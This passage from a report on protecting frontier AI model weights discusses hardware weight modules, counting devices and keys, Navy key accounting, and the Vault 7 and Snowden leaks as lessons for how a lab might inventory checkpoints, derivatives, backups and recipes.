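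2. The lab sends the weights in encrypted form, and the module decrypts them internally.
3. The module writes the weights to a part of its memory that accepts data only once.
4. Prompts go into a separate part of the memory, which also holds the intermediate values and the answers. Fixed circuits let the module calculate with the weights but never copy them into this part.
5. An independent monitor checks that the chip performs only valid operations, and raises a fault if it doesn't.
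6. If somebody tries to open the case, the module detects this and erases its secrets.

The closest existing device to a weight module is the hardware security module, which banks and other organisations use to protect cryptographic keys. Its chips are fairly simple, while a weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI accelerator. Cryptographers have spent decades working out which operations a key module can safely perform, and nobody has done the same for AI models. A model's answers always reveal something about it, so Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens instead of all the probabilities, withholding the model's reasoning, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

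Nobody has built a complete module, and Gekker and colleagues expect production to be several years away. They cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. They suggest the finished module should slow a model by less than 10%, and accept that it may suit only the most sensitive uses.

Other designs would tie weights to hardware in different ways. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes hardware that could require any weights leaving an accelerator to be encrypted. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips that run a model correctly only if their tiny manufacturing differences match a stored fingerprint, and others with the weights built permanently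 into the silicon. If the weights were built in, the number of chips would be close to the number of copies, although the factory would presumably need a design file that contained the weights.

### Counting devices and keys

With secure weight modules, the lab could count the modules and the keys instead of copies of the encrypted file, which would be useless without the key.

Modules are physical objects with serial numbers, so a lab can count them to find out whether any are missing, which it can never do by counting files. If each host needed eight modules, the fleet serving item 0431 would need 80,000. If the lab found only 79,994, it would know six were missing and could set the key server to send those six nothing more.

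Keys are harder to count because they are data, and anyone who can read one can write it on a card. The count is reliable only if the hardware generates the key and never releases it. If an administrator can export the key, the lab is relying on a secret that is far easier to steal than the original 2 TB of data.

Somebody also has to decide which modules receive the weights. Gekker and colleagues leave open who should generate, hold and replace the keys, and note that the hardware maker usually does this in current confidential computing. *Tessera* (2026), a design for sending encrypted weights to small devices, also relies on the manufacturer to install each device's identity keys. A dishonest employee of the manufacturer might be able to give a fake module a genuine identity, and the lab's key server would then send it the weights. The lab could require three of five officers to approve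 each release, but they might not be independent, since a chief executive might have appointed all five.

Modules would also have no effect on copies that people made before loading the weights into them. The proposed accelerator only runs models, so training would still happen on ordinary machines. Run 12 would still save 4,320 checkpoints, and engineers would still make most derivatives outside the modules. Gekker and colleagues treat protecting training as a separate project and write that current work on confidential computing focuses mainly on running models.

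Recipes are outside the modules too. RAND's researchers note that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A customer or employee could also distill the model from its answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem that must be solved before the modules can fulfil their purpose.

### How the US Navy accounts for keys

Governments have kept inventories of copyable secrets for decades. One of the most thorough systems covers the cryptographic keys that protect American military communications. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) requires a continuous chain of receipts as keys change hands, as well as periodic inventories and destruction records. If a custodian finds a key that isn't on the account's books, the custodian has to report it. Each item normally has a code that sets the minimum level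 of accounting:

| Code | Material | Minimum accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | To a central office by serial number, from production to destruction |
| 2 | Physical | To a central office by quantity, from production to destruction |
| 4 | Physical | Locally by quantity, after the central office has a record of receipt |
| 6 | Electronic | To a central office, from production to destruction |
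| 7 | Electronic | Locally, to the facility that generated the key |

The rules for electronic keys are less strict than the table suggests. An electronic key has its own accounting number only if the Navy designates it "copy none, move once". Keys from certain local generating devices have no code at all. Even this system therefore numbers individual electronic keys only if they may not be copied, a condition that almost no model at an AI lab would meet.

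The Navy also has an advantage that no register could give a lab, because its keys expire. A key may be valid for a day, a week or a month, after which staff destroy it. If the Navy suspects that someone has copied a key, it can replace the key early. The thief may still be able to read old messages but not new ones. A lab can't make stolen weights expire, although they lose value as better models become available.

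Receipts and inventories are also poor at detecting someone who copies a key and returns the original. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold keys and other secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985, often by photographing them. The FBI caught him after a tip from his former wife.

### The CIA's lost hacking tools

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), made public in redacted form in 2020, concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. If an AI lab had the same uncertainty about a theft from Run 12, its loss could be anywhere from less than a tenth of one 2 TB model to the equivalent of 17 models.

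The CIA couldn't narrow the range because it didn't monitor users' activity on the network or keep robust server logs. Staff shared administrator passwords, removable drives had no effective controls, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The network nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. It was one of many specialised systems the CIA ran outside its main network, much as a lab might run a research cluster outside its central controls.

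The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, about a year after it happened. If the thief had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2020) quotes an account of the later trial, according to which the CIA became more certain of how much had been stolen. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the leak.

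The theft gives some support to keeping valuable files in a few protected places. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools. The folder had better protection than the rest and, at several terabytes, was harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the folder contained newer ones. But the folder's absence is inferred from what WikiLeaks chose to publish, and a theft of up to 34 terabytes could easily have included it.

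### The Snowden documents

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), began copying documents in bulk on 12 July 2012. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) explains that his first stage of copying triggered no alerts because his job involved moving large amounts of data between servers. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive was unusually full, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

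Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013. His employer started looking for him on 3 June, when he didn't return from leave, and reported him to the NSA two days later. The first newspaper story appeared the same day, almost 11 months after the bulk copying began. Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, told ABC News that he didn't understand why the agency's systems had failed to raise an alarm (*NSA Chief Keith Alexander*, 2013).

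Six months later, investigators still didn't know everything Snowden had taken, according to officials quoted by WGBH (2013). The published figures differ partly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000–200,000 | Documents shared with reporters | Alexander, October 2013 |
| 1.7–1.8 million | Documents taken | Mike McConnell, vice chairman of Snowden's employer |
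| More than 1 million | Documents he "touched" and may have downloaded | Alexander, May 2014 |
| About 1.5 million | Documents removed | The House committee, 2016 |
| Fewer than about 1,500 | Documents that the press had published or mentioned by August 2016 | Calculated from the committee's "less than one-tenth of one percent" |

The lowest estimate comes from Reason's *NSA*, citing Reuters, and the next two come from The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014). In an interview quoted there, Alexander admitted that the NSA could not accurately count what Snowden took, only what he had accessed. Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take* reports that the director of national intelligence later lowered the official figure to about 1.5 million.

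The House Intelligence Committee's review treats 1.5 million as the number of documents Snowden removed, although the committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls the figure an estimate. The committee did not interview Snowden, and much of the review's section on what he took is still secret. Alexander's admission is a good reason to treat the figure as an upper estimate, not a count.

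Because the Defense Department couldn't tell which documents a foreign government might have, it reviewed all 1.5 million. A lab that can't tell which models an insider copied would similarly have to assume that the insider had copied every model they could read.

The NSA had much better records than the CIA, since it could at least reconstruct what Snowden had accessed. But both agencies learned of their losses because someone wanted the public to see the documents. A thief who wants to use a frontier model privately, or sell it to a government, has no reason to publish anything.

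### What completeness could mean for each item

Checkpoints are the easiest items to count when they are first made. One program saves them in order, so the lab can compare its log of saves with the files in storage and the deletion records. If every checkpoint from a training run has either a current location or a deletion record, the inventory of that run's checkpoints is complete for the cluster where they were saved. To account for copies elsewhere, the lab would also need unbroken records of every read and transfer since the first save.

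**Derivatives** have no such sequence, because anyone who can read a model's weights may be able to make a derivative of it. A lab can reasonably claim, at most, that every set of weights it found on its own machines has an entry with known parents. It could support that claim with storage that rejects unregistered files, comparisons of weights, and a test of how many hidden decoys its scans find. Distilled models need separate records of their teachers.

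**Running copies** change too quickly for a permanent total, but the lab can aim for a complete list of the hosts that could decrypt a model during a given hour. The key server's log and the hosts' attestations would support that list, as long as nobody has forged an attestation or exported the key. Secure weight modules would help most here, because the lab could check the list against a count of physical devices.

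An inventory of backups can be complete only if the lab knows every storage system, tape and discarded drive that might hold one. Purchase records and serial numbers are the best evidence of which devices existed. Old unencrypted media are the main difficulty, since destroying an encryption key doesn't make them unreadable.

A lab can't count every copy of a recipe, even in principle, because people remember recipes. It can use access records and the history of each compartment to keep a complete list of the official files and of everyone it has allowed to read them, but it can't list everyone those people have told.
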